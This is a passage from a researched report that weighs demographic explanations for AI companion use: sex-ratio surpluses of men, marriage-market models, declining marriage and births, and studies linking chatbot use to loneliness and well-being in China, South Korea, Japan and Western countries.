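Falling births can thus leave men unmatched even where nobody chooses the sex of a child, and the number depends on how fast births fall. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare recorded 1.138 million births in 2004 and 1.081 million in 2011, a decline of about 0.7 percent a year. For men born in those years, a two-year age gap between husbands and wives adds little more than a percentage point to the surplus.

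Cho did a similar calculation with real Korean cohorts, pairing men aged 20 to 49 with women three years younger. The result was a shortage of men in 1985 but a surplus of 1.23 million by 2020, or 11.2 percent of men in that age range. (The table labels the men in the denominator as unmarried, but at 10.9 million they must be all Korean men of those ages.) Falling births, rather than sex selection, account for at least a quarter of the surplus, because moving the women's age range down by three years replaces those aged 47 to 49 with those aged 17 to 19, who were fewer by at least 300,000.

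*South Korea's preference for sons*, in the South China Morning Post, cites a demographer's lower estimate of about 800,000 men who may be unable to marry local women. Some of them will marry women from abroad, which the South Korean government has encouraged. All these calculations also assume that every woman wants to marry, but many do not.

### The surplus-men argument

The argument from surplus men to AI companions has four steps:

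1. China and South Korea have more men than women of marrying age.
2. Men who cannot find a partner look for a substitute.
3. Companion AI is one such substitute.
4. Places with more surplus men should therefore have more companion use, chiefly by men.

The surplus of men can explain only part of the use of AI companions in China. With 115 men per 100 women, the 15 surplus men are 7 percent of all young adults. Accounting for the age gap between partners and for falling births raises this to about 10 percent. The S&P survey implies that about 22 percent of online adults in China use AI for companionship. Even if every unmatched man did so, unmatched men would make up less than half of the users. The survey also can't be used to test the prediction across countries, because it covered China, India and South Korea, which all have a history of sex selection, and no country with a balanced sex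 ratio.

Most known users are also too young for a surplus of men to have kept them from marrying. Korean men who first married in 2020 were 33 on average, while more than four in five Zeta users are in their twenties or younger. A shortage of women could make it harder for younger men to find girlfriends, but among Koreans aged 20 in 2020, Cho found 107.5 single men per 100 single women, barely above the natural ratio at birth.

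### What men do when women are scarce

Several economists have compared Chinese regions with different sex ratios to see how a shortage of women changes behaviour. Their results suggest that men and their parents mostly respond by competing harder for a wife.

Wei and Zhang studied saving in 122 rural counties and 70 cities. Families with a son saved more where the local sex ratio was higher, while otherwise similar families with a daughter did not save less there. The pattern also held across provinces and over time. To separate cause from effect, they used the fines that provinces had set for unauthorised births more than a decade earlier. Those fines affected how many parents selected for sons, but had no obvious direct effect on how much families saved later. The relationship still held, and could account for about half of the rise in household saving between 1990 and 2007.

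Families use the money to make a son marriageable. In 26 villages in Guizhou, a poor southern province, grooms' families saved as much as half of their income in the year before a wedding. The median wedding cost them more than eight times the local income per person. In a later review, Wei and Zhang (2016) also link higher sex ratios to rising house prices, and report that where the ratio is higher, families with sons are more likely to start businesses and take risky jobs.

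The evidence on crime is less secure. Edlund and colleagues compared arrests for violent and property crime in 30 provinces from 1988 to 2004. In their preferred estimate, a 1 percent rise in the sex ratio among people aged 16 to 25 goes with a 3.4 percent rise in crime. The additional men could by themselves raise crime by at most 0.5 percent, so men must also have been behaving differently. Edlund and colleagues attribute one-seventh of the growth in crime to the sex ratio, though their own figures (3.4 × 4 / 82.4) give about one-sixth. The estimate should not carry much weight, because it turns negative once they allow for nationwide changes from year to year and becomes positive again only when they also give each province its own trend.

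Edlund and colleagues also looked at marriage in 2,871 counties in the 2000 census. Where the sex ratio was 10 percent higher, the share of men who had never married was about 1.5 percentage points higher. It would have been about seven points higher if the number of married men had stayed the same. Many of the extra men must have been married already or have found wives, perhaps because men move between counties for work. Because of this possible migration, the researchers warn against a causal reading. Even so, a count of surplus men in a place is a poor guide to how many of them are single.

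Their model of competition treats marriage as a lottery. Men buy tickets with money, effort or risk, and each winner gets one wife. For a large population, their formula reduces to:

h = z · q · ln(1/q)

Here h is what each man spends, z is what marriage is worth to him, and q is the share of men left unmatched. If q is zero, nobody has to compete. Spending then rises with q until 37 percent of men are unmatched (about 158 men per 100 women), after which men begin to give up. Wei and Zhang describe a related model in which the turning point is above 200 men per 100 women. At 13 or 18 percent unmatched, a worse shortage of women should make the average man try harder to marry rather than settle for a chatbot.

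The men in these models start out identical, unlike real men. A poor 40-year-old in a village with no single women may have stopped competing for a partner years ago, and he fits the surplus-men argument much better than a student does. Men who are still competing can also use an AI companion, for example to practise. But the studies don't support the idea that a shortage of women generally leads men to look for substitutes.

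### Why the known users are mostly women

Women are the majority of known users of Chinese romance apps. In October 2024, Asia Business Daily reported company figures that put women at 65 percent of Zeta's users. Because young men outnumber young women in South Korea, that share meant a young woman was about twice as likely as a young man to use Zeta. In the United States, which has no comparable surplus of men, surveys find more romantic use among men. This pattern is the reverse of the prediction that a surplus of men would make men the main users, although the Asian figures don't come from representative samples.

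A surplus of men doesn't obviously explain women's use of AI companions either. It gives women more partners to choose from and more influence over the one they choose. Edlund and colleagues found that where the ratio of men to women was higher, husbands spent more time on housework and wives had more say in decisions. On that evidence, women in such places should have less reason to want an AI boyfriend.

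One reply is that men use other products, such as HiWaifu or general assistants. Doubao's user total doesn't separate men from women, so it could include many men. This is a good reason not to treat the companion apps as the whole market, but it isn't evidence that those users are surplus men. Counting games and pornography as substitutes too would make the argument more plausible, but it would no longer explain companion AI.

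Obscenity rules may also explain part of the female majority among users in China, by removing sexual content that men would have used. Lai and Cheon note that Chinese regulation extends to private exchanges and that companies' content policies make sexual topics risky to discuss. In the American survey by Willoughby's team, young men were twice as likely as young women to have used a romantic chatbot for sexual purposes, so a ban on sexual content could well put off more men than women.

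This explanation is easier to check in South Korea, where Zeta opened its adults-only mode in August 2025, ten months after the 65 percent figure. If a lack of sexual content had been keeping men away, their share of users should have risen since then. Scatter Lab could find out from its own records.

Surplus men are often rural and poor, so researchers who recruit young people in cities may miss them. Wei and Zhang report that most of China's unmatched men come from low-income households. In the countryside, families with a solid house were less likely to have an unmarried adult son at home, while house quality made no difference for daughters. Marriage markets are also local, with 89 percent of rural couples coming from the same county.

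But many apps are free and most Chinese people are online, so poverty better explains why these men would spend little on companions than why they wouldn't use them. If they really don't use them, they can't be the reason companions are popular in China.

### A provincial test

The studies of saving and crime use data from before companion apps became common, but their methods would work for companion use. The most useful comparison would be between men born in different provinces and years:

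ln U = β · ln R + province effect + birth-year effect + controls

U is the share of unmarried men from one province and birth year who use a companion at least weekly, and R is the sex ratio at birth in that group. The province effect removes lasting differences between provinces, such as wealth, and the birth-year effect removes national differences between age groups. Researchers would run the same calculation for women and for married men. They would need to count people who use assistants such as Doubao as companions, as well as those who use dedicated apps.

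Where people were born matters more here than where they live. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the Seventh National Population Census (No. 4)* (2021) gives the sex composition of all 31 provinces, but it counts residents of every age. Migration changes those numbers, and Edlund and colleagues point out that women are more likely than men to leave poor areas. A high ratio of men to women among residents could therefore reflect a weak local economy, which might affect companion use in other ways. To avoid this problem, Edlund and colleagues used the ratio in each man's province of birth. The old fines for unauthorised births would be a further safeguard, since they shouldn't affect anyone's interest in chatbots.

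If a surplus of men drives AI companion use, use should rise with a province's ratio of men to women, clearly among unmarried men and less among women and married men. If unmarried men's use did not rise with the ratio in a large sample, the surplus-men argument would fail even if millions of them had AI girlfriends. If everyone's use rose equally, something else about the provinces with high ratios would be the more likely cause.

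The sample would have to be very large. In the crime study, the sex ratio among people aged 16 to 25 typically differed from the average by only about 3 percent. If use of AI companions rose in proportion to the ratio, a difference of that size might raise the share of men using them from 20 to 20.6 percent. Detecting that increase reliably would take around 70,000 men in each of the two groups compared, which is feasible with a company's records but not with an ordinary survey.

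South Korea has much larger regional differences. By Cho's index for 2021, unmarried men outnumbered unmarried women by 2.5 percent in Seoul and by 34.9 percent in North Gyeongsang, a province in the southeast. On the same assumption, a survey of about 700 single men in each place could detect the difference in use. This would be an inexpensive first check, but it would not be decisive, because young people have been leaving the provinces for the capital region, and those who stay may want an AI companion more or less than those who leave.

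## Marriage markets and the choice to stay single

A surplus of men leaves some men single regardless of their wishes. Many other people are single because they, or the people they met, chose not to marry. Economists have a model of this choice that, unlike the surplus of men, helps explain why women might use AI companions.

### Becker's model

In 1973 the economist Gary Becker proposed that two people marry only if both expect to be better off than they would be single. Economists call the resulting pattern a marriage market: who pairs with whom, given who is available and what each would gain over staying single. In Becker's main version, the couple's total decides the matter:

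Z_mf > Z_m + Z_f

Z_mf is everything the couple would have together, including income, meals, children and companionship. Z_m and Z_f are what the man and the woman would each have alone. If he would gain 30 points from marrying and she would lose 10, they can still marry, because he can give her some of his gain, for instance by doing more of the housework.

That only works if she can rely on him to do it. Other models assume that partners can't trade gains this way, so each of them has to gain from the match. *Skill Premia and Pre-Marital Investments in Marriage Markets*, a 2026 paper, makes this assumption and defends it on the ground that people often disagree about whether to pair up. In such a model, the woman who would lose 10 points refuses, however much the man would gain.

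A person's reservation value is the least they will accept from a partner before preferring to stay single. An AI companion could raise it or lower it:

- If the companion is worth more to someone when single than when married, it is a substitute for a partner and raises the reservation value.
- If it is worth more within a marriage, perhaps because it supplies affection that a spouse doesn't, it is a complement and lowers the reservation value.

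If a user would value an AI companion equally whether married or single, the companion has no effect on whether they marry, even if they value it highly. The popularity of companions is therefore not evidence that they discourage marriage.

### A worked example

In a simple model, two people meet and each rates the other at random from 0 to 100. Each accepts anyone above 50, so each says yes half the time and a quarter of meetings end in a match. If an AI companion makes single life worth 10 points more to one of them, that person accepts only people above 60.

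| Who has a companion | Meetings that end in a match | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% | |
| One of them | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | down 20% |
| Both | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | down 36% |

The effect on a whole population would be smaller, because most people don't use AI companions. About a fifth of online adults in China and South Korea use AI for companionship. If the same share of each sex had the higher threshold, 23 percent of meetings would end in a match, a fall of 8 percent.

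The example also leaves out repeated search. People who fail to match can meet someone else, so much of the effect is a delay in matching. At the original rate, 94 percent of people would have matched after ten meetings, compared with 83 percent if everyone had an AI companion.

Even that overstates the fall, because the threshold would rise by less than 10 points. People turn down someone rated 45 partly because they hope to meet someone better. Suppose people meet one candidate a year, marry for good, and value each future year at four-fifths of the one before. A threshold of 50 then reflects 25 points for single life itself and 25 for the prospect of a better match. If single life becomes worth 10 points more to everyone, that prospect becomes worth less because other people get choosier too. The threshold settles at about 54, and 21 percent of meetings end in a match. After ten meetings,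 91 percent of people would have found someone. The effect is larger for people who meet few candidates. After three meetings, the share who have found someone falls from 58 to 51 percent.

The model also leaves out children, pressure from parents, and people's tendency to agree about who is attractive. It holds the number of meetings fixed, though a person who spends every evening with an AI companion may meet fewer people. Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026), in *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?*, model dating sites, which affect meetings by changing how easy it is to search and how many people are available. An AI companion could affect both the number of meetings and the value of single life.

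### Marriages and births

The table gives recent official rates, with the year in brackets.

| | Marriages per 1,000 people | Births per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4.8 (2025) | 5.6 (2025) |
| Japan | 4.0 (2024) | 5.7 (2024) |
| South Korea | 4.4 (2024) | 4.7 (2024) |
| United States | 6.1 (2023) | 10.7 (2024) |
| European Union | 4.0 (2023) | 8.2 (2023) |

Europeans marry no more often than the Japanese but have more children, partly because about two in five births in the European Union are outside marriage. *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* (Yanagimoto, 2026) puts Japan's share at 2.4 percent in 2020, the lowest among the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Where unmarried people rarely have children, anything that discourages marriage is likely to reduce births too.

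Global Times' *China records 6.77 million marriage registrations* (2026) reports that registrations rose 10.8 percent in 2025 and describes a rule change that May that let couples register anywhere in the country. Yicai Global's *New Marriages in China Sink to 18-Year Low in First Nine Months* (2026) reports that marriages then fell year on year by 6, 9 and 15 percent in the first three quarters of 2026, to a nine-month total of 4.65 million. Caixin attributes the longer decline to fewer people of marrying age, later first marriages, and young people's working and living conditions.

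Figures on people who have never married are harder to compare because countries report them for different ages. In Japan in 2020, 25.8 percent of men and 16.4 percent of women aged 45 to 54 had never married. Among Koreans aged about 50, both shares were about nine percentage points lower. About a quarter of American 40-year-olds had never married in 2021, though some of them lived with a partner. In China, nearly all women in their late forties had married by the 2020 census, so the decline in marriage there is mostly among younger people.

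Japan's level of childlessness is less unusual. In *The Economics of Childlessness*, Baudin, de la Croix and Gobbi (2026) estimate how many people would remain childless if each year's rates of first births by age continued. The share is more than a third in Japan, as in Finland and Spain, and about a quarter in several other Western countries.

### Why women may decline marriage

Yanagimoto's time-use figures for Japan show how differently marriage can affect men and women. They come from a household survey and cover people aged 25 to 54 from 2005 to 2023.

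| Hours per week | Single men | Married men | Single women | Married women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housework and childcare | 3.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 36.8 |
| Paid work, including commuting | 48.7 | 49.1 | 41.7 | 22.3 |
| Everything else, excluding sleep | 59.7 | 58.4 | 60.8 | 52.9 |

Married men do one hour more housework and childcare a week than single men, while married women do 27 hours more than single women. Marriage itself doesn't cause the whole difference, because the single people in the table all had jobs and no children, whereas many of the wives had children and some had no job. But a woman in Japan deciding whether to marry is usually also deciding whether to have children, so the comparison is close to the one she faces.

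The result is similar when the same people are followed before and after a first child. A year after the birth, mothers had lost about 25 hours of paid work and 34 hours of leisure a week, while fathers had lost one hour of work and seven of leisure. A woman with a good career has more to lose, and Yanagimoto finds that Japanese women with higher earnings are less likely to be married, while higher-earning men are more likely to be.

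In Yanagimoto's model, couples divide their time after the wedding, and the partner with the higher wage has more say. A woman therefore can't hold a man to a promise to do half the housework, so a marriage that would make the couple better off in total may not happen.

However, single people aged 25 to 34 in Japan's 2021 National Fertility Survey most often said they were single because they hadn't met the right person, not because of housework. The freedom of single life was a reason for 31 percent of women and 26.6 percent of men, and hobbies were a reason for 24.5 percent of women and 22.4 percent of men. These gaps between women and men are much smaller than the gap in housework.

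In South Korea, men and women differ more in their views of marriage itself. In Statistics Korea's 2022 social survey, 22 percent of unmarried women thought people should marry, compared with 37 percent of unmarried men. A Korean wife has traditionally cooked for her husband's family on holidays and for rites honouring his ancestors. In Japan, the wife of an eldest son has often looked after his ageing parents, and in China, in-laws may press a couple to have a child soon. Many families have dropped these customs, and it is hard to know how many women refuse marriage because of them.

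Housing costs may stop a couple from marrying, but they don't obviously make marriage less attractive to women than to men, because in China and South Korea custom puts much of the expense on the groom's family. Chinese officials evidently think housing matters. 林 (2026), in *前三季度全国结婚登记464.8万对*, reports that Huangshi, a city in Hubei province, pays newlyweds 40,000 yuan towards a new home if it is a first marriage.

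### From declining marriage to using a companion

The evidence from China and from Zeta's early users fits women's reluctance to marry better than it fits the surplus of men. If the surplus were the explanation, we would expect male users, because it leaves men without partners. If women decline marriage because of its terms, an AI boyfriend could appeal to them as romance without the housework or the in-laws.

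But when a woman refuses a man, both stay single. If women in the worked example accept only partners above 60 while men still accept anyone above 50, matches fall from 25 to 20 percent of meetings, and the numbers of single men and single women rise equally. Predicting mostly female users requires the further assumption that companions suit the women who refuse better than they suit the men who are refused. That is plausible, since a man who wanted a wife and children gets neither from a chatbot, but nobody seems to have tested it.

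Interviews with users don't strongly support the marriage explanation either. Zhang and Li (2025), in *The Real Her?*, interviewed 14 Chinese women in 2024, nearly all in their twenties. The women wanted comfort, relief from stress, and company that didn't oblige them to manage someone else's feelings. The last of these resembles a complaint about marriage, but it applies to friendship as well. Many users of companion apps are also only 16 or 20, when marriage and in-laws are still a distant concern.

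A 20-year-old participant in Chen and Hiniker's study thought about marriage in nearly the terms of Becker's model. She used the Chinese app Maoxiang, where her companion played a professor. She said that because she had already had an ideal relationship with him, she could probably accept whatever marriage her family arranged, even one without love, as long as it didn't harm her or her interests. The companion had lowered what she required of a husband, so in economic terms it was a complement to marriage.

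### Replacing a partner, filling a gap, or accompanying one

Some people use an AI companion only while they lack a partner. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study began an AI relationship after a breakup and deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. A man who had returned to his companions after a year away said he would need them less if he had a partner. Such users' reservation value may not have changed.

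Others treat the relationship as practice. One participant called hers "a trial run", and a man said his companion had made him a better boyfriend for the future. People wanted this kind of practice before language models. In *What factors attract people to play romantic video games?*, Koike, Loughnan and colleagues (2020) found that the more their 281 Japanese participants wanted to build social skills, the more they tended to want to play romance games. If the practice works, it should make users more attractive to other people and so lead to more matches.

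There is also evidence that AI companions can replace human relationships. A man in Chen and Hiniker's study considered his Grok companion a perfect model and noticed women's faults more when he compared them with it. Another participant said she had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim". Even a companion meant to fill a temporary gap can be hard to give up. Seven of the 16 participants broke up with their companion, and five of those seven went back.

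The same person can see an AI companion as both a help to human relationships and a replacement for some of them. Among partnered young Americans who used romantic AI, Willoughby and colleagues found that 68 percent thought it enhanced their real relationships and 54 percent used it to replace particular human relationships, so at least 22 percent must have said both. The replaced relationships did not necessarily include the one with their partner, but at least half of regular users wished that their partner behaved more like the AI.

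Regular users also had less stable relationships and communicated less well with their partners. Willoughby and colleagues concede that, because they surveyed people only once, they can't tell whether the AI harmed the relationship, unhappy partners sought out the AI, or both.

*Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a Chinese survey that asked 503 people directly about marriage. All of them had had a romance with a virtual character in the past year, and most were recruited through players of romance games. Those who found the relationship more authentic, or felt closer to the character, were less inclined to marry. Those who felt happy and competent in it had more favourable views of marriage. The link between closeness and less interest in marriage was stronger among men. Because everyone surveyed had a virtual partner, the results can't show whether people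 with one want to marry less than people without. Many of the characters were also scripted, so they could not respond as freely as a language model.

Two studies have followed people over time. In one, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people at random and found that using a companion chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships over 21 days. Random assignment makes this the best evidence on cause and effect, but three weeks is too short to show much about effects on marriage.

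The other is *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, the two-year study of Reddit posts and interviews, which had no random assignment. It compares changes in the posts of Replika users with changes in those of similar people. Users showed more signs of distress and also wrote more about other people. Talayeh Aledavood, who worked on the study, told Aalto University that companions quietly raise "the perceived cost of human relationships" and that people stop reaching out over time. If she is right, companions are substitutes for human relationships in the economist's sense. Reddit posts can't show who later found a partner, though, and no study appears to have followed companion users long enough to see who marries.

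### What economists have estimated

Economists don't yet seem to have modelled how AI companions affect marriage, and the nearest work is on older technology. In Yanagimoto's model, better leisure technology, such as video games and social media, makes single life more attractive because married people have less free time to enjoy it. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of Japanese women aged 45 to 54 who had ever married fell from 92.8 to 83.6 percent. In the model, leisure technology accounts for 4.9 percent of that fall, or about half a percentage point.

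Even this small estimate is uncertain, because Yanagimoto infers the improvement in technology from single men's free time instead of measuring it directly. That free time rose by about five hours a week, but some of the rise could come from Japan's 2019 limits on overtime or from the pandemic.

The largest factor in the model is that husbands do more of the housework than before, which accounts for 19.2 percent of the fall in marriage. Husbands earn more per hour than their wives, so the couple gives up more income when the husband does the housework. This result counts against the argument that women refuse marriage because husbands do too little, but it depends on the model treating a fairer division of housework as a loss of efficiency and leaving out any value that a wife might place on fairness. All the factors together explain only 21.1 percent of the fall.

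Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) propose a different mechanism in *Wide and Shallow*. They argue that digital technology has favoured many shallow ties over the few deep ones that need time in person, and that this has made partnerships harder to form and keep. It isn't obvious where AI companions fit, because they take up time that a person could spend with others, but users often describe the relationship as deep.

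AI could also affect marriage through the job market. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* quotes the sociologist Alice Evans, who suggests that AI might cut graduates' wages, and with them their status and romantic prospects, while companions offer affection on demand. This is a prediction, published by an institute that promotes marriage. If marriages do fall, it will be hard to separate the effect of companions from that of lost jobs.

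### Which causes which

Whether weak marriage markets raise demand for AI companions is a separate question from whether companions lower marriage rates, and the answer could be yes to either one alone. A lonely single man, for example, might take up a companion and be just as likely to marry as he would have been without it.

Some evidence supports the claim that poor marriage prospects raise demand for AI companions. The Institute for Family Studies' *AI Lovers Are Coming But We Don't Have to Accept Them* reports that 80 percent of unpartnered young Americans earning at least $100,000 opposed AI partners or were uncomfortable with them, compared with 64 percent of those earning under $40,000. Poorer Americans are less likely to marry, so this difference fits the claim. But these figures only measure attitudes, and the two groups differ in many ways besides their marriage prospects. American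 data on actual use point the other way, since married people use romantic AI more than people who are dating. In the seven-country study, people who used AI for emotional support were also more likely than non-users to have a partner.

AI companions can't explain most of the decline in marriage so far, because the decline came first. China had about 13.5 million marriages in 2013 and 6.8 million in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Xiaoice launched in 2014, just as the fall began, but the timing is almost certainly a coincidence. In South Korea, marriages rose by 14.8 percent in 2024, the year Zeta launched. That doesn't show that Zeta is harmless, because most of its users were years away from the usual age of marriage.

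Companions could still lower marriage rates in future, and they may be closer substitutes for a partner than video games are. Researchers could test this using the closures of Chinese companion services in the summer of 2026. They could compare people who lost a companion with similar people whose app stayed open, and see who was dating a year later and who had married after five years. If companions discourage marriage, those who lost one should be more likely to find a partner. Some observers suspect that China's rules were partly meant to raise births, and this comparison would also show whether they could.

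## Isolation, living alone and loneliness

Lack of company is a separate explanation from lack of a partner, because some single people have plenty of company and some married people have very little. Technology companies favour lack of company as the explanation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sees chatbots as a way to help the many people who would like more contact with others. If lack of company explains national differences, AI companions should be most popular in countries where people have the least company. Several recent trials have tested the separate question of whether companions make their users less lonely.

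### Three conditions that need not go together

Living alone means being the only person in a household. Social isolation means having few contacts or ties, which an observer could count. Loneliness is the feeling that one's ties fall short of what one wants.

A widow who lives alone but sees her sisters every day is neither isolated nor lonely. A man who lives with his mother to look after her and sees almost nobody else is isolated, but if he likes his life that way, he isn't lonely. A student with three flatmates and a full calendar can be lonely because none of her friends knows her well. The student seems the most likely of the three to confide in a chatbot, but neither household statistics nor a count of her contacts would show that she is lonely.

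### Do the national figures match companion use?

The household figures below come from 2020 censuses, except Germany's, which come from its annual household survey. The last column averages answers from 2018 to 2020 to a Gallup question about whether people have relatives or friends they can count on in trouble. The question measures support rather than contact, but a lack of support is close to social isolation, and Gallup asked the question in all five countries.

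| | One-person households, share of households | People living alone, share of population | No one to count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 41% | 20% | 10% |
| Japan | 38% | 17% | 12% |
| South Korea | 32% | 13% | 20% |
| United States | 28% | 11% | 8% |
| China | 25% | 9% | 19% |

Companion use isn't consistently higher in countries where more people live alone. In the S&P survey, it was slightly higher in China than in South Korea, although a smaller share of Chinese people live alone. In the seven-country survey of emotional support, Germans used AI less than Americans did, although they are almost twice as likely to live alone. Germany, the Netherlands and France had the lowest use in that survey, and living alone is more common in all three than in Spain or Britain, which had the highest. The survey's national samples were uneven, but nothing in it suggests that living alone raises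 use. Many people who live alone are also old. In Japan, about a third of them are 65 or over, whereas most users of character chat are young, and the teenagers among those users usually live with their parents.

The Gallup column matches companion use a little better. About a fifth of people in both China and South Korea have no one to count on, and the two countries have similar companion use. However, Germans are slightly more likely than Americans to have no one to count on, and they use AI less for emotional support. Two pairs of countries are far too few to establish a pattern, and no survey has measured companion use in all five countries with the same question.

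Loneliness is the hardest of the three to compare. Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, cites a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate that loneliness affects one in six people worldwide, or almost 1.4 billion. Osmonbekov cites a Gallup figure of more than a billion. The WHO found that 24 percent of people in low-income countries were lonely, compared with 11 percent in high-income countries. Among people aged 13 to 29, it found that between 17 and 21 percent were lonely.

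In official surveys, about 39 percent of people in Japan and 38 percent in South Korea say they feel lonely at least occasionally, and 4 or 5 percent in each country say they often do. In the United States, 16 percent told Pew that they felt lonely or isolated all or most of the time, and a 2022 survey for the European Commission found 13 percent in the European Union. These figures aren't a sound basis for ranking East Asian and Western countries, because the questions differ and people in some countries may be less willing to admit to loneliness or to choose the top of a scale.

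### Three possible causes

One argument is that isolation drives companion use, because some people can't get as much company as they want and a chatbot is available at any hour. A rival claim is that use causes isolation, because it takes up evenings people could spend with friends. A third possibility is that something else causes both. For example, someone who moves to a new city for work leaves their friends behind and has more empty evenings, and might try a chatbot without the isolation causing the use or the use causing the isolation.

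Under all three explanations, users would be lonelier than non-users on average, so a survey that asks people once can't distinguish between them. CRÉDOC (2026), a French research centre that studies living conditions, found that 23 percent of people under 40 used an AI for psychological support or had one as a friend or lover, and that such use was linked to feeling lonely, a link that fits all three explanations.

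*Scientists observe "striking" link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey of 5,663 adults in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland in autumn 2023. The survey covered both loneliness and face-to-face contact, so it can show whether users lack company or only feel that they do. Between 9 percent (Ireland) and 18 percent (Italy) used "chatbot friends" such as Replika. Users were lonelier than non-users in France, Germany, Italy and Poland, and more distressed in all six countries. But use was not related to how often people met friends, relatives or colleagues face to face in any of the countries.

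So users in these countries resembled the lonely student more than the isolated carer. The survey found no link with loneliness in Ireland, but its Irish sample contained only about 50 users, too few to show that Irish users are different. The survey also took place less than a year after ChatGPT came out, when people who sought friendship from a chatbot were a more unusual group than they are now.

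### The 12-month study

Following the same people over time helps to show whether changes in loneliness come before or after changes in the use of AI for companionship. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), published in Psychological Science, reports on a year-long study of this kind. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), half of the 2,149 adult participants lived in Britain, 28 percent in the United States, 14 percent in Canada and 8 percent in Australia. They answered up to four surveys, four months apart, and 979 completed all of them.

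In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially, which included regular conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. Between 26 and 30 percent had done so in each survey. Participants also rated how emotionally isolated they had felt on a single question and answered a broader set of questions about social connection.

In outline, a study like this estimates two equations:

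loneliness next time = a · loneliness now + b · use now

use next time = c · use now + d · loneliness now

When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question, lonelier people went on to use chatbots more, and people who used chatbots more went on to become lonelier. With the broader measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict weaker connection. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that people felt less socially connected after using AI more, which is the one link Folk and Dunn did not find.

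In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the disagreement by saying that emotional isolation is a passing feeling, whereas social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves. A few months of chatbot use might change the first without changing the second. The disagreement could also come from what the measures cover. If chatbots affect only how emotionally close people feel to others, a score that also covers other kinds of connection will show a smaller effect.

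The two results may also not conflict. Two links of similar size can differ in whether they reach statistical significance, so the study doesn't establish that use affects one measure more than the other. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. A result that appears on only one of two measures could be due to chance.

Even if both links are causal, loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other only weakly. Folk told 404 Media that the two effects were small and about equal, and that other changes in people's lives could explain both. Suppose, for illustration, that b and d are both 0.1. A rise of one unit in loneliness would then raise chatbot use by 0.1 units four months later. That would add only 0.01 units of loneliness after another four months, and each further cycle would add a hundredth as much as the one before.

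### Character.AI users with few close ties

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026) is the study that looks most closely at people with few friends. The Stanford-led team surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, and 237 of them also donated their chats, which contained about 465,000 messages.

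The researchers measured social networks by asking how many relatives and how many friends people could talk to about private matters. They measured well-being by averaging the answers to six questions. Only one was about loneliness, and the others covered satisfaction with life, good and bad moods, support and belonging. They measured companionship use in three ways, which gave very different totals. Only 12 percent of people chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51 percent described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of those who donated chats, 93 percent had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship.

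People with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main reason, which supports the claim that isolation drives use. But the link was weak. A typical difference in network size was associated with a difference of about 3 percentage points in the share naming companionship. Single people were slightly less likely than people with partners to name companionship, and being single was only weakly related to having a small network.

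Those who mainly wanted companionship scored about half a point lower on well-being, on a scale where people typically scored between four and five. The gap was wider among those who used chatbots intensively or confided in them more, but only when the researchers relied on people's stated main reason for using chatbots rather than on descriptions of the relationship.

Zhang and colleagues found that the gap in well-being was about the same whatever the size of a person's network, and a further test ruled out all but a very small difference. The gap should be smaller or reversed among people with small networks if companions make up for a lack of friends, and larger if companions are especially bad for isolated people.

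News reports have suggested otherwise. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use among people with smaller networks went with poor well-being. In the study's own model, more intense use went with higher well-being, and most of all among people with small networks:

change in well-being per unit of intensity = 0.25 − 0.11 × network size

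Intensity and network size are both measured in standard deviations (SDs, or typical distances) from the average. The slope is 0.36 for someone whose network is one SD below average and 0.14 for someone whose network is one SD above. Heavy users with few close ties were worse off than people with many close ties, but better off than light users with few. The press account may have merged two separate results, that small networks were associated with lower well-being and that intensive companionship use was too.

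This doesn't show that heavy use helps isolated people either. The intensity score includes both how long people use their chatbots and how attached they feel to them, and cheerful people may give more enthusiastic answers.

Much of the same team later surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about 12 months (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later well-being. At the second survey, people who used them more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as chatbot use displacing time with others, but they measured that time only at the second survey, so it could have fallen before chatbot use rose. The indirect effect on well-being was also tiny, at about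 0.02 SD. In addition, 63 percent of the original participants did not return, and heavy users were among those most likely to drop out.

### What happens when researchers assign the chatbot

Randomized trials avoid the bias that arises when lonely people choose to use chatbots. The earliest influential ones were encouraging. According to Knowledge at Wharton, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that a single 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a smaller effect. Talking to the chatbot every day for a week also reduced loneliness.

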